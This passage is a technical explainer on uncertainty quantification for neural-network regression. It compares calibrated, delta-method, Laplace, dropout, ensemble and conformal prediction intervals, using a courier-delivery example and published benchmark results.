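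The intervals largely keep their average coverage in simulations even though none of the g networks measures estimation error. This is likely because the networks' errors are errors in probability. Suppose the noise is standard normal and the estimated probabilities near the lower endpoint are all 2 percentage points too high. The true probability below the endpoint is then 0.5% instead of 2.5%. If the estimates are 2 points too low, it is 4.5%. The average is still 2.5%, so small errors that average zero in probability don't lower average coverage, whereas errors that average zero in minutes do. The intervals do get longer on average, because the first error moves the endpoint outward by 0.62 standard deviations and the second moves it inward by only 0.27.

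### The guarantee and its condition

Wu and Politis prove that coverage reaches at least 1 − α at every input as the sample grows, if the outcomes and inputs are bounded and their distribution is smooth enough. They also prove that the adjusted interval has at least this coverage for finite samples, under much stronger conditions.

The strongest condition is that every trained network performs as well at every input as the best possible network of its size. Wu and Politis first allow for a shortfall that shrinks as the sample grows, but then set it to zero. They know of no theorem that establishes the condition and call it "possible but may not be practically accomplishable". The condition also assumes away the errors that the method should compensate for, because if training always finds the best possible network, neither the sample nor the random seed affects the result. The only error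 left is that the network can't represent the true probabilities exactly.

The grid must also be coarse enough that the true probabilities at neighbouring points differ by more than this remaining error, so that moving one grid point outward compensates for the error. These differences add up to at most 1, so the smallest can't exceed about half a percentage point with 200 grid points, but can be as large as 25 points with five. If the courier's grid extends to the slowest mountain deliveries, a city parcel has practically no chance of arriving between the last two grid points, so the condition fails there for any realistic network.

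A weaker guarantee is that coverage is sufficient with high probability once the sample is large. This has been proved for a version that uses kernel estimates, and Wu and Politis conjecture that it also holds for networks.

### Simulated coverage and length

Wu and Politis tested the calibrated interval with 200 grid points on the six simulated models in which their standard interval mostly undercovered. In Model 1, where the ideal length is 3.92, the recommended, unadjusted version gave these results:

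| Neurons per layer | Coverage, n = 2,000 | Length | Coverage, n = 10,000 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.951 | 4.66 | 0.952 | 4.28 |
| 20 | 0.956 | 5.16 | 0.950 | 4.43 |
| 30 | 0.962 | 5.56 | 0.951 | 4.61 |
| 40 | 0.966 | 5.81 | 0.952 | 4.75 |
| 50 | 0.968 | 5.95 | 0.953 | 4.83 |

Coverage is at or above the nominal level throughout, but the intervals are 9% to 52% longer than ideal. Rounding outward to the grid explains little of the extra length. With 2,000 cases the outcomes span roughly 17 units, so rounding adds less than 0.2 units. Most of the extra length must come from errors in the estimated probabilities, and larger networks fitted to the smaller sample have larger errors.

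Across all six models, coverage ranged from 94.9% to 97.4%. Where the noise variance depends on the input, the calibrated interval can be shorter than the standard interval and have higher coverage. In Model 4 with 10,000 cases and 10 neurons per layer, the calibrated interval covered 96.2% with an average length of 7.19, while the standard interval covered 94.3% with an average length of 8.45.

The choice of endpoints also affects coverage. In Model 1, choosing the shortest interval containing 95% of the estimated probability gave coverage of only 92.5% to 93.9%, because the search tends to select places where the estimates happen to rise too steeply.

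### The wine data

In the test on real data, Wu and Politis predicted ratings of Portuguese wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from eleven measured properties. They kept the training sets small, with 199 red and 195 white wines, and tested on 1,120 red and 3,763 white ones. The plain quantile and pertinent intervals in this comparison come from earlier work with generative networks, which take random numbers as additional inputs and learn to produce outcomes with the right distribution. Interval lengths are in rating points.

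| Method | Red: coverage | Red: length | White: coverage | White: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 0.937 | 2.63 | 0.824 | 2.89 |
| Pertinent | 0.942 | 2.86 | 0.944 | 3.47 |
| Calibrated | 0.952 | 2.62 | 0.927 | 2.91 |
| Calibrated, adjusted | 0.971 | 2.96 | 0.958 | 4.88 |
| Calibrated, wider network | 0.962 | 3.11 | 0.943 | 4.08 |
| Calibrated, wider network, adjusted | 0.971 | 3.63 | 0.952 | 4.12 |

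On the white wine data, the pertinent interval is 20% longer than the plain one and its coverage is 12 percentage points higher, the clearest gain from the pertinent method in either paper. The ratings are whole numbers, which probably exaggerates the gain, because a slightly longer interval that reaches the next whole number covers many more wines. Whole-number ratings would also explain why coverage rises and falls irregularly as the grid changes.

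The adjusted interval's 95.8% coverage on white wine is less impressive than it looks, because the interval usually spans most of the range of ratings whatever the wine's properties are. The grid has five points, which divide the range into four gaps. The unadjusted interval spans at least one gap, and the adjustment normally adds two more.

Wu and Politis also used the test results to choose the best of six grid sizes for each method, and selected the generative networks' settings in a similar way. A user would have to make these choices without test results. With 200 grid points, as in the simulations, the smaller networks' adjusted interval covered 93.1% of white wines and had a length of 3.27. All the wine results come from one training sample per colour, so they give little indication of how much coverage would vary with another sample.

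### The cost of retraining

If one training run takes ten minutes on a single machine, 1,000 bootstrap networks take about a week, Ben Arie and Gorfine's 300 runs take 50 hours, and a calibrated interval with 200 grid points takes 33 hours. Once trained, each set of networks can be used for any number of new inputs. The runs are independent, so with enough machines the waiting time can approach that of a single run, although the total computation stays the same. Wu calls the bootstrap's memory requirement heavy and lists a less demanding way to build pertinent intervals as future work.

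## The delta method, Bayesian approximations and ensembles

Few firms have the computing budget to train a thousand bootstrap networks. Other methods need less computation because they estimate the model's error from the fitted network, or from a handful of networks trained on the original data. The delta method and the Laplace approximation use the shape of the training loss around the fitted weights. Monte Carlo dropout randomly changes one network, and a deep ensemble compares networks from several training runs.

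### The delta method

In linear regression, the matrix used for the fit also gives the variance of the estimation error. The delta method extends this to a network by treating its prediction as linear in the weights for small changes in them. Let g(x) be the gradient at x, which lists the rate at which the prediction changes with each weight. If another training sample had moved the weights by a small amount Δ, the prediction would have changed by about g(x)′Δ. The variance of the prediction is therefore about g(x)′Cg(x), where C is the covariance matrix of the fitted weights over repeated samples.

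Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, build C from two matrices. The curvature matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. The matrix S averages, over the training cases, each case's loss gradient multiplied by its own transpose, so it measures how much the cases pull the weights in different directions. Together they give

Var[f̂(x)] ≈ g(x)′H⁻¹SH⁻¹g(x)/n.

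A new sample changes the average gradient of the loss by a random amount with covariance S/n, and the fitted weights then move furthest in the directions where the loss is flattest. The sandwich formula gives the resulting covariance of the weights.

For squared error and constant noise variance, a common approximation to H simplifies the result. With G for the table that has the n training gradients as its rows, the prediction interval becomes

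f̂(x) ± z·σ̂·√(1 + g(x)′(G′G)⁻¹g(x)).

In a linear model, the gradient is x and G is X, so this is the exact regression interval with z in place of t. Hwang and Ding constructed asymptotically valid intervals for neural networks in 1997, but Calvo-Pardo and colleagues point out that their work covers only networks with a single hidden layer and sigmoid activation.

Gibson and colleagues use the same matrices to approximate a bootstrap that gives every training case a random weight. Their method, Ribbon, doesn't refit the network but calculates a first-order approximation of how far its parameters would move. It then multiplies the variance by a single factor, chosen so that the intervals reach their target coverage on validation data. This factor can correct intervals that are too narrow everywhere, but it can't correct errors in their relative widths across inputs.

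### Flat directions

The formula uses the inverse of G′G, which often does not exist for a neural network. An example is a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x), fitted at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the optimum is not unique. For positive x the gradient is (3x, 2x), and G′G is Σx² times the matrix with rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). That matrix has determinant 36 − 36 = 0, so G′G has no inverse.

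This kind of non-uniqueness does little harm because the predictions do not change along the flat direction. A generalised inverse gives the variance σ²x²/Σx², the same as for a straight line through the origin.

Having more weights than training cases is a more serious problem. The wider networks in Wu and Politis's simulations had 2,901 weights but only 2,000 training cases in the smaller samples. The weights can then move in at least 901 independent directions without changing any training prediction to first order, but moving them in some of those directions would change the prediction at a new input. The training data contain no information about how far to move them. The noise estimate σ̂ can also fail in such networks, as it does for the residual-based interval.

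A network's training loss also has separate minima, and the delta method describes only the area around one of them. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, used this kind of local approximation in place of retraining a small image classifier and got uncertainty estimates a tenth the size of those from dropout. They suspect that the approximation missed the variation between training runs. Their theory, like that of Gibson and colleagues, also assumes that the weights are identifiable from the data, which they concede is doubtful for deep networks.

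### The Laplace approximation

A Bayesian analysis updates a prior distribution over the weights with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. The exact posterior of a network usually cannot be computed. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance H⁻¹/n if the prior is flat and the loss is the negative log-likelihood. The curvature measures how quickly the posterior falls away from its peak, whereas in the delta method it measured sensitivity to the sample.

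If the assumed noise distribution is correct, S and H are approximately equal in large samples, and the two variance formulas agree. If the distribution is wrong, they can differ a lot. Suppose the courier estimates one mean from 80 city deliveries and another from 20 mountain deliveries, with standard deviations of 4 and 14 minutes, but assumes a single noise variance. The pooled variance is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 196 = 52. The curvature formula then gives the mountain mean a standard error of √(52/20) = 1.6 minutes, while the sandwich formula gives the correct √(196/20) = 3.1. For the city, the curvature formula gives 0.8 minutes instead of 0.4.

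A prior that is not flat makes the matrix invertible. If each weight has an independent normal prior with variance τ², the posterior covariance is σ²(G′G + λI)⁻¹, where λ = σ²/τ² and I is the identity matrix. Practitioners who add λ for numerical reasons call it damping. In directions that the data do not constrain, the posterior keeps the prior's variance. Suppose the noise variance is 16 and the part of g(x) in those directions has a squared length of 0.01. These directions add 16 to the prediction's variance if λ is 0.01, and 0.16 if λ is 1. The first value of λ doubles the total predictive variance and the second hardly affects it, and the training data do not determine which is right. The sandwich formula, with the same approximate curvature, gives these directions no variance.

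Gibson and colleagues found that Laplace intervals undercovered in one test and were too wide in another. In the first, they fitted networks with ten hidden neurons to a noisy sine curve and checked how often nominal 90% confidence bands contained the true curve. Because confidence bands exclude noise variance, this tests the estimate of model error alone. Within the range of the training inputs, Laplace bands contained the curve 75% of the time, compared with 90% for Ribbon, whose scale they had calibrated. In the second, they tested prediction intervals on California house prices, and the Laplace intervals were too wide. They attribute this to their choices of curvature approximation, prior and damping.

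On that network, which had only 31 weights, both methods took a few hundredths of a second after training, compared with about two seconds for an ensemble and 19 for sampling the posterior directly. With a million weights, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so analysts keep only its diagonal, the blocks for individual layers or a low-rank approximation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a protection against overfitting. At each training step, it switches off every neuron with probability p, the dropout rate. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do so when the network makes predictions:

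1. Train one network with dropout.
2. At a new input, run the network T times, often 50, with different neurons switched off each time.
3. Take the average output as the prediction and the variance of the outputs as the variance of the estimation error.
4. Add an estimate of the noise variance and calculate the interval from the sum.

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) summarises the Bayesian reading, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016. They showed that the procedure amounts to variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a distribution from a simpler family. Each run of the network is then a draw from that approximate posterior.

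The main objection is that the dropout rate largely determines the spread. Suppose the last layer adds up 100 neurons, each of which contributes 0.47 minutes to a prediction of 47. If dropout acts on this layer alone and scales up the surviving neurons by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average at 47, the variance of the output is

100 × 0.47² × p/(1 − p).

The standard deviation is 1.6 minutes at a dropout rate of 0.1, 2.4 minutes at 0.2 and 4.7 minutes at 0.5. The formula does not include the number of training cases, so if ten times as much data left the contributions at 0.47, the dropout spread would stay the same even though the real estimation error would be smaller. The spread may shrink in practice, because retraining can change the contributions and a variant called concrete dropout learns the rate during training, but the basic procedure does not ensure that the spread shrinks at the same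 speed as the estimation error.

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, say that adjusting a single dropout rate can't give the right spread at each input. In simulations by Calvo-Pardo and colleagues, dropout intervals had the correct coverage only at the rates that gave the most accurate predictions. Users can find these rates with validation data.

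In the sine-curve test, dropout bands covered 88% within the range of the training inputs, close to the 90% target. Outside that range, they did not contain the true curve at any test point in any of ten trials.

### Deep ensembles

The M members of a deep ensemble differ only in their random seeds. In regression, each member is usually a mean–variance network, with outputs f̂ₘ(x) and v̂ₘ(x). The combined prediction and variance are

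f̄(x) = (1/M) Σ f̂ₘ(x),

v̄(x) = (1/M) Σ v̂ₘ(x) + (1/M) Σ (f̂ₘ(x) − f̄(x))².

The first sum in the variance estimates the noise, and the second measures the networks' disagreement. The 95% interval is f̄(x) ± 1.96·√v̄(x). Three networks might predict one delivery as follows:

| Network | Mean (minutes) | Variance | Squared distance from the average mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 14 | 9 |
| 2 | 47 | 16 | 0 |
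| 3 | 50 | 18 | 9 |
| Average | 47 | 16 | 6 |

The total variance is 16 + 6 = 22, so the interval is 47 ± 9.2 minutes. Network 2 alone would give ± 7.8. Dividing the sum of squared distances by M − 1 instead of M, as is usual for a sample variance, raises the variance between networks from 6 to 9 and the half-width to 9.8. With ten networks the choice matters much less. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no appreciable improvement from using more than ten members.

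The disagreement between the networks comes only from the training runs, as Jiménez and colleagues showed, so it leaves out shared bias and much of the sampling variation. It tends to be larger where data are sparse, because little there constrains their predictions. But if unusual roadworks during the recorded month made all three predictions 2 minutes too high, the disagreement would not change.

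### How much the missing part matters

Let v₁ be the variance of the estimation error due to the sample, and v₂ the variance between training runs. Sluijterman and colleagues show that, if the two are independent, the average of M networks has variance

v₁ + v₂/M.

Averaging reduces only the run variance, but the ensemble interval still includes nearly all of a single network's run variance. With ten networks and v₂ = 9, the disagreement term averages 8.1, while the averaged prediction has a run variance of only 0.9. The surplus of 7.2 can make up for errors that the ensemble doesn't measure. If the noise estimate is correct, the interval from ten networks is therefore wide enough when the sampling variance and squared bias total less than 0.8 times the run variance.

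Defenders of ensembles have evidence that sampling variance is often that small. Jain and Bates trained a separate ensemble on each of up to 25 randomly reweighted versions of a data set, then separated the uncertainty due to the data from the uncertainty due to the training runs. The uncertainty due to the data was 11% as large as that due to the training runs for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 30% for the much larger ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble recovered 84% to 98% of the uncertainty due to the training runs. They conclude that ensembles capture most of the uncertainty, and suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce it more than collecting data.

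However, all four tasks were classification, and the measure was information-theoretic rather than a variance. The regression simulation by Jiménez and colleagues suggests the opposite. With 100 training cases, the ensemble captured only about a sixth of the reference variance, which would make the sampling variance roughly five times the run-to-run variance. Sampling variance probably matters most with small data sets, and the skin-lesion result fits that pattern.

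Ensembles have also compared well with other methods. Even Sluijterman and colleagues, who criticise them, cite earlier studies in which ensembles clearly outperformed variational inference and dropout, including on data unlike the training data. Much of this evidence concerns tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, which, as Jain and Bates note, often depend only on ranking cases by uncertainty. Coverage also depends on the size of the uncertainty estimate. In the sine-curve test, the ensemble's 90% bands contained the true curve only 18% of the time. If the errors were normally distributed, the networks' spread was about a seventh of their actual error. Gibson and colleagues warn against generalising from this result because they deliberately used very small networks.

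### Adding the sampling part

Sluijterman and colleagues estimate the missing sampling variance without training whole new ensembles. They save a copy of each member part of the way through its training. Once training ends, they simulate new outcomes from the member's own mean and variance outputs, return to the saved copy and repeat only the last part of the training on those outcomes. Because the retraining starts late, the network will probably end in the same minimum, so the change in its prediction should reflect the new outcomes rather than the randomness of a new training run. The average squared change estimates v₁.

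Suppose repeating the last part of training changed the three networks' predictions by 2, −2 and 2 minutes, so that the estimate of v₁ is 4. With v₂ estimated at 9, the variance of the averaged prediction is 4 + 9/3 = 7, and the total with noise is 23. The ordinary formula gave 22, so in this example its surplus nearly made up for the part it leaves out. With only three networks the estimates are very uncertain, and the method allows for this by using a t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% multiplier for the confidence interval is 4.30 with three networks and 2.26 with ten.

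They prove that the confidence intervals have at least their nominal coverage if all the errors are normal with mean zero and the repeated training reproduces the sampling error correctly. The zero-mean assumption rules out bias. If a share r of the training is repeated, the method takes as much computation as training M(1 + r) networks.

The table compares the methods. None of them measures bias.

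| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | Part of the estimation error captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | Well-defined optimum; predictions nearly linear in the weights | One training run and calculations with the curvature matrix | Sampling variation around one minimum |
| Laplace approximation | As above, with correct noise distribution and suitable prior | As above | Sampling variation around one minimum; the prior sets the variance in flat directions |
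| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout rate happens to give the right spread | One training run; about 50 runs of the network per prediction | No specific part; the rate largely sets the size |
| Deep ensemble | Run variation large enough to make up for what is missing | M training runs, often 5 to 10 | Run variation; sampling variation only indirectly |
| Bootstrapped deep ensemble | No bias; repeated training stays in the same minimum | Equivalent of M(1 + r) training runs | Run and sampling variation |

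In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), the dropout network took 2.6 hours to train, while the ten ensemble members took about an hour each on a more powerful processor.

### The turbine-temperature study

In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on aircraft-engine records from Rolls-Royce. The networks predicted the gas temperature in the turbine from three shaft speeds and two pressures. They were trained and validated on 122 engines and tested on six others. Each network had three hidden layers, and five-fold cross-validation chose the width, learning rate and other settings. The nominal level was 95%.

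Two of the labels are misleading. The "bootstrap" trains ten networks on the same data, as a deep ensemble does, without resampling. The "delta" interval uses only the standard deviation of held-out residuals, not the gradient with respect to the weights. Barry-Straume and colleagues describe a version that propagates measurement error in the inputs, but they lacked the input covariances it requires.

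| Label in the study | Basis of the interval | Coverage | Average width | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 70.6 °C | 9.1 °C |
| Bootstrap | Ten networks, same data | 35% | 6.8 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Delta | Held-out residuals | 94% | 32.2 °C | 6.7 °C |
| Lower–upper bound | Limits output by the network | 98% | 39.7 °C | 7.6 °C |
| Mean–variance | Variance output by the network | 96% | 37.1 °C | 6.5 °C |

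The ensemble had the most accurate predictions but by far the worst coverage, at 35%. Its half-width of 3.4 °C is smaller than its average error, so it could not have covered 95%. According to the method's description, the interval includes a noise variance from validation residuals, but the reported width is too small to include one. The residual-based interval implies a standard deviation of 8.2 °C, and adding that to the ensemble's spread would give a width of about 33 °C, close to the other methods. The 35% therefore comes from an interval that contains only the disagreement between networks, and is not a fair result for deep ensembles. The mean–variance method's 96% coverage is closer to a fair result, since that method is described as adding the spread of five networks to the variance output.

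The residual-based interval is the narrowest of the four with coverage near the target. If the errors are normal, raising its coverage from 94% to 95% would mean widening it by about 4%, to roughly 34 °C. Held-out residuals include estimation error as well as noise, which explains why such a simple method can compete.

In the study's results by flight phase, the dropout intervals covered only 53% of temperatures during takeoff but nearly all of them during climb and cruise. These figures are inconsistent with the overall ones. The dropout intervals average 70.6 °C wide overall but at most 63.5 °C in any phase, and the residual-based interval covers 94% of temperatures overall but more than 99% in every phase. The phase results must come from different models or test cases. The overall coverages are also rough estimates, because they come from six test engines.

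### A benchmark with small training sets

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage on one simulated and four real regression data sets. They drew 50 random training sets of each size, from 30 to 500 cases, and tested every fitted model on the same held-out cases. All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with outputs for the mean and the variance. They also tested two other Bayesian methods. Bayes by Backprop learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, and SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through late in training. The table shows the average coverage of nominal 90% intervals, in percent, at the largest training size for each data set.

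| Data set | Training cases | Single network | Dropout | Deep ensemble | Bayes by Backprop | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 500 | 4 | 84 | 56 | 77 | 56 |
| Energy use of buildings | 200 | 2 | 92 | 81 | 86 | 92 |
| Strength of concrete | 500 | 11 | 59 | 39 | 55 | 51 |
| Robot arm | 500 | 20 | 85 | 69 | 72 | 74 |
| Yacht resistance | 100 | 0 | 76 | 89 | 80 | 94 |

Most of the intervals undercover, mainly because of overfitting. The single networks, trained for 500 passes through the data, fitted the training outcomes so closely that their variance outputs collapsed and their intervals covered almost nothing. An ensemble averages such variances, so its intervals again consist mostly of the disagreement between its networks. On the simulated data, the ensemble's average width fell from 0.64 to 0.44 as the training set grew from 30 to 500 cases, and its coverage fell from 60%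 to 56%. More data reduced the disagreement but did not restore the missing noise variance. Dropout intervals widened from 0.64 to 0.78 over the same range, and their coverage rose from 60% to 84%. Dropout during training probably limited the overfitting and so kept the noise estimate from collapsing.

The concrete and yacht results need more caution. Even intervals calibrated on held-out cases covered only 59% of test cases for concrete and 71% for yacht at the largest training sizes, so the test cases probably differed systematically from the training cases. On the other three data sets, those intervals covered between 87% and 92%, so the ensemble's shortfall there is harder to attribute to the data.

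Rankings also changed between data sets. At these sizes, dropout had higher coverage than the ensemble on four of the five data sets and lower coverage on the yacht data. With 50 simulated training cases, the standard deviation of coverage across training sets was 5 percentage points for dropout and 17 for SWAG, even after Zhan and colleagues excluded the SWAG runs that failed to converge.

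## Conformal prediction

Bootstraps, ensembles and the delta method estimate a network's error from its own training data, and each misses part of that error. Conformal prediction instead measures the network's errors on cases outside the training data and uses the ranks of those errors to set the interval. It assumes only that the data are exchangeable, and it guarantees marginal coverage at every sample size for any network and any noise distribution.

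### Exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable if every possible order of them is equally likely, as each of the six orders of three deliveries would be. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

Exchangeable cases can be dependent. Suppose snow slows all of one week's deliveries to a similar degree. If one delivery was slow, the others are more likely to have been slow too, but a delivery's position in the list still gives no information about its time. If traffic instead gets worse from week to week, the latest deliveries tend to be the slowest, so the cases are not exchangeable. Shuffling the old records makes them exchangeable with one another, but not with next month's deliveries.

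### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version trains the network only once. Barber and colleagues, in their paper on conditional inference, trace it to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002 and a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, who called it inductive conformal prediction. It has five steps:

1. Divide the data at random into a training part and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the network on the training part alone.
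3. Calculate the absolute error |Yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)| for each calibration case.
4. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, meaning (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call it Q. If k is greater than n, Q is infinite.
5. For a new input x, report the interval f̂(x) ± Q.

Suppose the courier firm holds back 19 deliveries and wants a 90% interval. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. The sorted errors, in minutes, are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.5, 2.9, 3.3, 3.6, 4.1, 4.7, 5.2, 5.9, 6.6, 7.4, 8.3 and 12.0. The 18th is 8.3, so a prediction of 47 minutes gets an interval from 38.7 to 55.3.

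With 9 calibration errors and a 95% level, k is 9.5 rounded up to 10. There is no tenth error, so the interval is infinite. A new error has a one in ten chance of being larger than all nine, so an interval based on the largest error would cover only 90%. A finite interval needs at least 19 calibration cases at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level.

### Why the coverage is guaranteed

The proof needs only the rank of the new case's error among all n + 1 errors.

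1. None of the n + 1 cases played any part in training, so the network is a fixed function that turns each case into an error. If the cases are exchangeable, their errors are too.
2. If no two errors are equal, the new one is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Each rank has probability 1/(n + 1).
3. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than Q, the k-th smallest calibration error. This happens exactly when the new error has rank k or lower.
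4. The probability of that is k/(n + 1). Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1).

In symbols,

1 − α ≤ coverage < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

With 19 errors and a 90% level, coverage is exactly 18/20. With 1,000 errors, it is at most a tenth of a percentage point above 90%. The n + 1 in the formula for k matters most in small samples. With 20 errors, the formula selects the 19th and gives 90.5% coverage, while taking the 18th, because 18 is 90% of 20, would give 18/21, or 85.7%.

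If some errors are equal, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but the upper bound can fail. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) encountered this in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* when they predicted the number of comments on Facebook posts. Many calibration scores were tied, and the intervals from one of their methods contained the true value more often than intended.

Romano and colleagues show that the guarantee holds for any fixed training set, so it applies to the network the firm trained. The guaranteed coverage is still an average over calibration sets, so coverage with a single set can be somewhat higher or lower.

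### Why estimation error is already included

The standard interval built from training residuals leaves out estimation error. Calibration errors are residuals on held-out data, so they already include estimation error, whether it comes from the sample, the training run or bias. Q therefore accounts for it without a separate estimate.

The allowance is an average over inputs. Every prediction gets the same Q, even where the network is much less accurate than usual.

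Conformal intervals remain valid when the network is poor, but they get wider. Suppose a fault makes the network predict zero minutes for every parcel. The calibration errors then equal the delivery times. If the error at the required rank in the sorted list is 62 minutes, the 90% interval is 0 ± 62 minutes. This interval still has the intended coverage, although it is useless to a customer.

Conformal prediction gives narrow intervals when the network predicts well. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) shows that conformal intervals preserve the consistency of the underlying estimator under the usual assumptions, and keep their marginal coverage even if those assumptions fail. In some settings, the width of the split conformal interval approaches the narrowest possible as the sample grows.

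Split conformal prediction holds out data for calibration, which leaves the network less to learn from. In the least-squares simulation in Barber and colleagues' jackknife+ paper, the method trained on 50 of the 100 cases. Coverage stayed at 90% throughout, but the intervals became extremely wide when the number of inputs approached 50, where a fit to 50 cases is unstable.

### Conformalized quantile regression

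The calibration step works with any score that measures how badly a case fits the model, as long as the calibration cases did not influence how the score is calculated. Romano and colleagues use this freedom to combine conformal prediction with quantile regression, so that the interval's width can vary with the input.

They train a quantile network on the training part, which gives a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x). The score of a calibration case is

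Eᵢ = max{l(xᵢ) − Yᵢ, Yᵢ − u(xᵢ)}.

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the limits and negative if it lies inside. For limits of 40 and 54 minutes, a parcel that takes 57 minutes scores +3, one that takes 38 scores +2, and one that takes 47 scores −7. Q is again the k-th smallest score, and the rank argument applies without change. The new interval runs from l(x) − Q to u(x) + Q, so it widens if the quantile network undercovers, which makes Q positive, and narrows if the network overcovers, which makes Q negative.

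Romano and colleagues tested this on eleven public data sets, with 20 random splits each and a target coverage of 90%. The conformal methods set aside half of the training data for calibration, while the unadjusted quantile network could use all of it. Interval widths are in multiples of the average absolute outcome.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 89.92% | 2.16 |
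| Split conformal, errors scaled by estimated spread | 89.95% | 1.81 |
| Quantile network, unadjusted | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Conformalized quantile network | 90.05% | 1.40 |

The unadjusted network lost only 1.5 points on average, much less than some of the quantile networks that Bai and colleagues trained. Regularisation probably explains much of the difference, since Romano and colleagues used dropout and early stopping and Bai and colleagues used none.

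More surprisingly, the conformalized intervals are also narrower than the unadjusted ones. Calibration can shrink intervals that are too wide, and it also lets the analyst choose the network's quantile levels freely. Romano and colleagues picked the levels that gave the shortest intervals in cross-validation on the training part, then used Q to restore the coverage.

The scaled version in the table divides each error by a second network's estimate of the typical error at that input. The second network is trained on the first one's training residuals. If the first network fits its training data almost perfectly, these residuals are close to zero and contain little information about where new errors will be large. The calibration step still corrects the average coverage, but the interval widths match the real spread of errors less closely.

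Conformalized quantile regression has a milder form of the same limitation, because it adjusts every interval by the same amount. For example, if the quantile network's 90% limits are 20% too narrow for both the courier's city deliveries (standard deviation 4 minutes) and mountain deliveries (14 minutes), the calibration step adds about 1.6 minutes at each end. Total coverage rises to 90%, but it is 91% in the city and 85% in the mountains.

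*A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) proves that this method and a closely related one both become efficient in large samples under additional assumptions. In the paper's experiments, the version by Romano and colleagues typically gave narrower intervals.

### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction uses every case for both training and calibration. To decide whether the interval at x should include a candidate outcome y, the analyst adds (x, y) to the n recorded cases and trains a network on all n + 1. The interval includes y if the absolute residual of the added case is no larger than the k-th smallest among the other n. The analyst repeats this for every candidate.

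When y is the true outcome, the added case is exchangeable with the others and training treats them all alike, so the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1 − α. Training residuals are usually too small, but the added case was also used in training, so its residual shrinks in the same way.

The intervals can be useless despite the guarantee. If a network can fit any n + 1 cases exactly, every residual is zero, no candidate is excluded and the interval is infinite. This happened in Barber and colleagues' simulation when there were more inputs than cases, unless they restricted the candidates to a finite range.

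Training a network once for each candidate outcome takes too long. With 100 candidate outcomes and ten minutes per run, the interval for a single parcel is ready after about 17 hours, which is after the parcel has arrived.

### Jackknife+

The ordinary leave-one-out interval, or jackknife, has no general coverage guarantee, because its residuals come from models trained on n − 1 cases and its prediction comes from a model trained on n. Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm that is always less accurate when trained on n cases than on n − 1, and the jackknife intervals built from it never contain the outcome.

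Their jackknife+ uses the leave-one-out models for the prediction as well. Write f̂₋ᵢ for the model trained without case i and Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ)| for its error on that case. The limits at x are

- lower: the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the values f̂₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down,
- upper: the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the values f̂₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ.

With 19 cases and a 90% level, these are the 2nd smallest and the 18th smallest. If removing a case hardly changes the predictions, the interval is nearly the same as the jackknife's. If they change a lot, their spread widens the interval. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains that the change restores the symmetry between the training cases and the new one, which makes a guarantee possible without further assumptions.

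The guaranteed coverage is 1 − 2α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. With 99 training cases, one new case and α = 0.1, the proof compares the errors of every pair among these 100 cases under a hypothetical model trained on the other 98. The case with the larger error is the harder one, and a case is called strange if it is the harder one in at least 90 of its 99 pairs.

A strange case is the harder one in all but at most 9 of its pairs. If there are s strange cases, they form s(s − 1)/2 pairs with each other, and in each pair at least one of them is not the harder. Therefore s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 9s, so s is at most 19. By exchangeability, the probability that the new case is strange is at most 19%. Barber and colleagues show that the interval can miss only when the new case is strange, so its coverage is at least 81%.

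The factor of two arises because each pair has its own model. With one model for all 100 cases, their errors would form a single ranking, and only ten cases could be in the top ten. With different models, A can be harder than B, B harder than C and C harder than A, so more cases can be strange. Barber and colleagues also construct an artificial example whose coverage approaches 1 − 2α in large samples, so the factor is not just a weakness of the proof.

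They expect coverage close to 1 − α in practice, and found it in simulations and tests on real data. They also prove it, up to a small error, for algorithms whose predictions at new inputs hardly change when one training case is removed.

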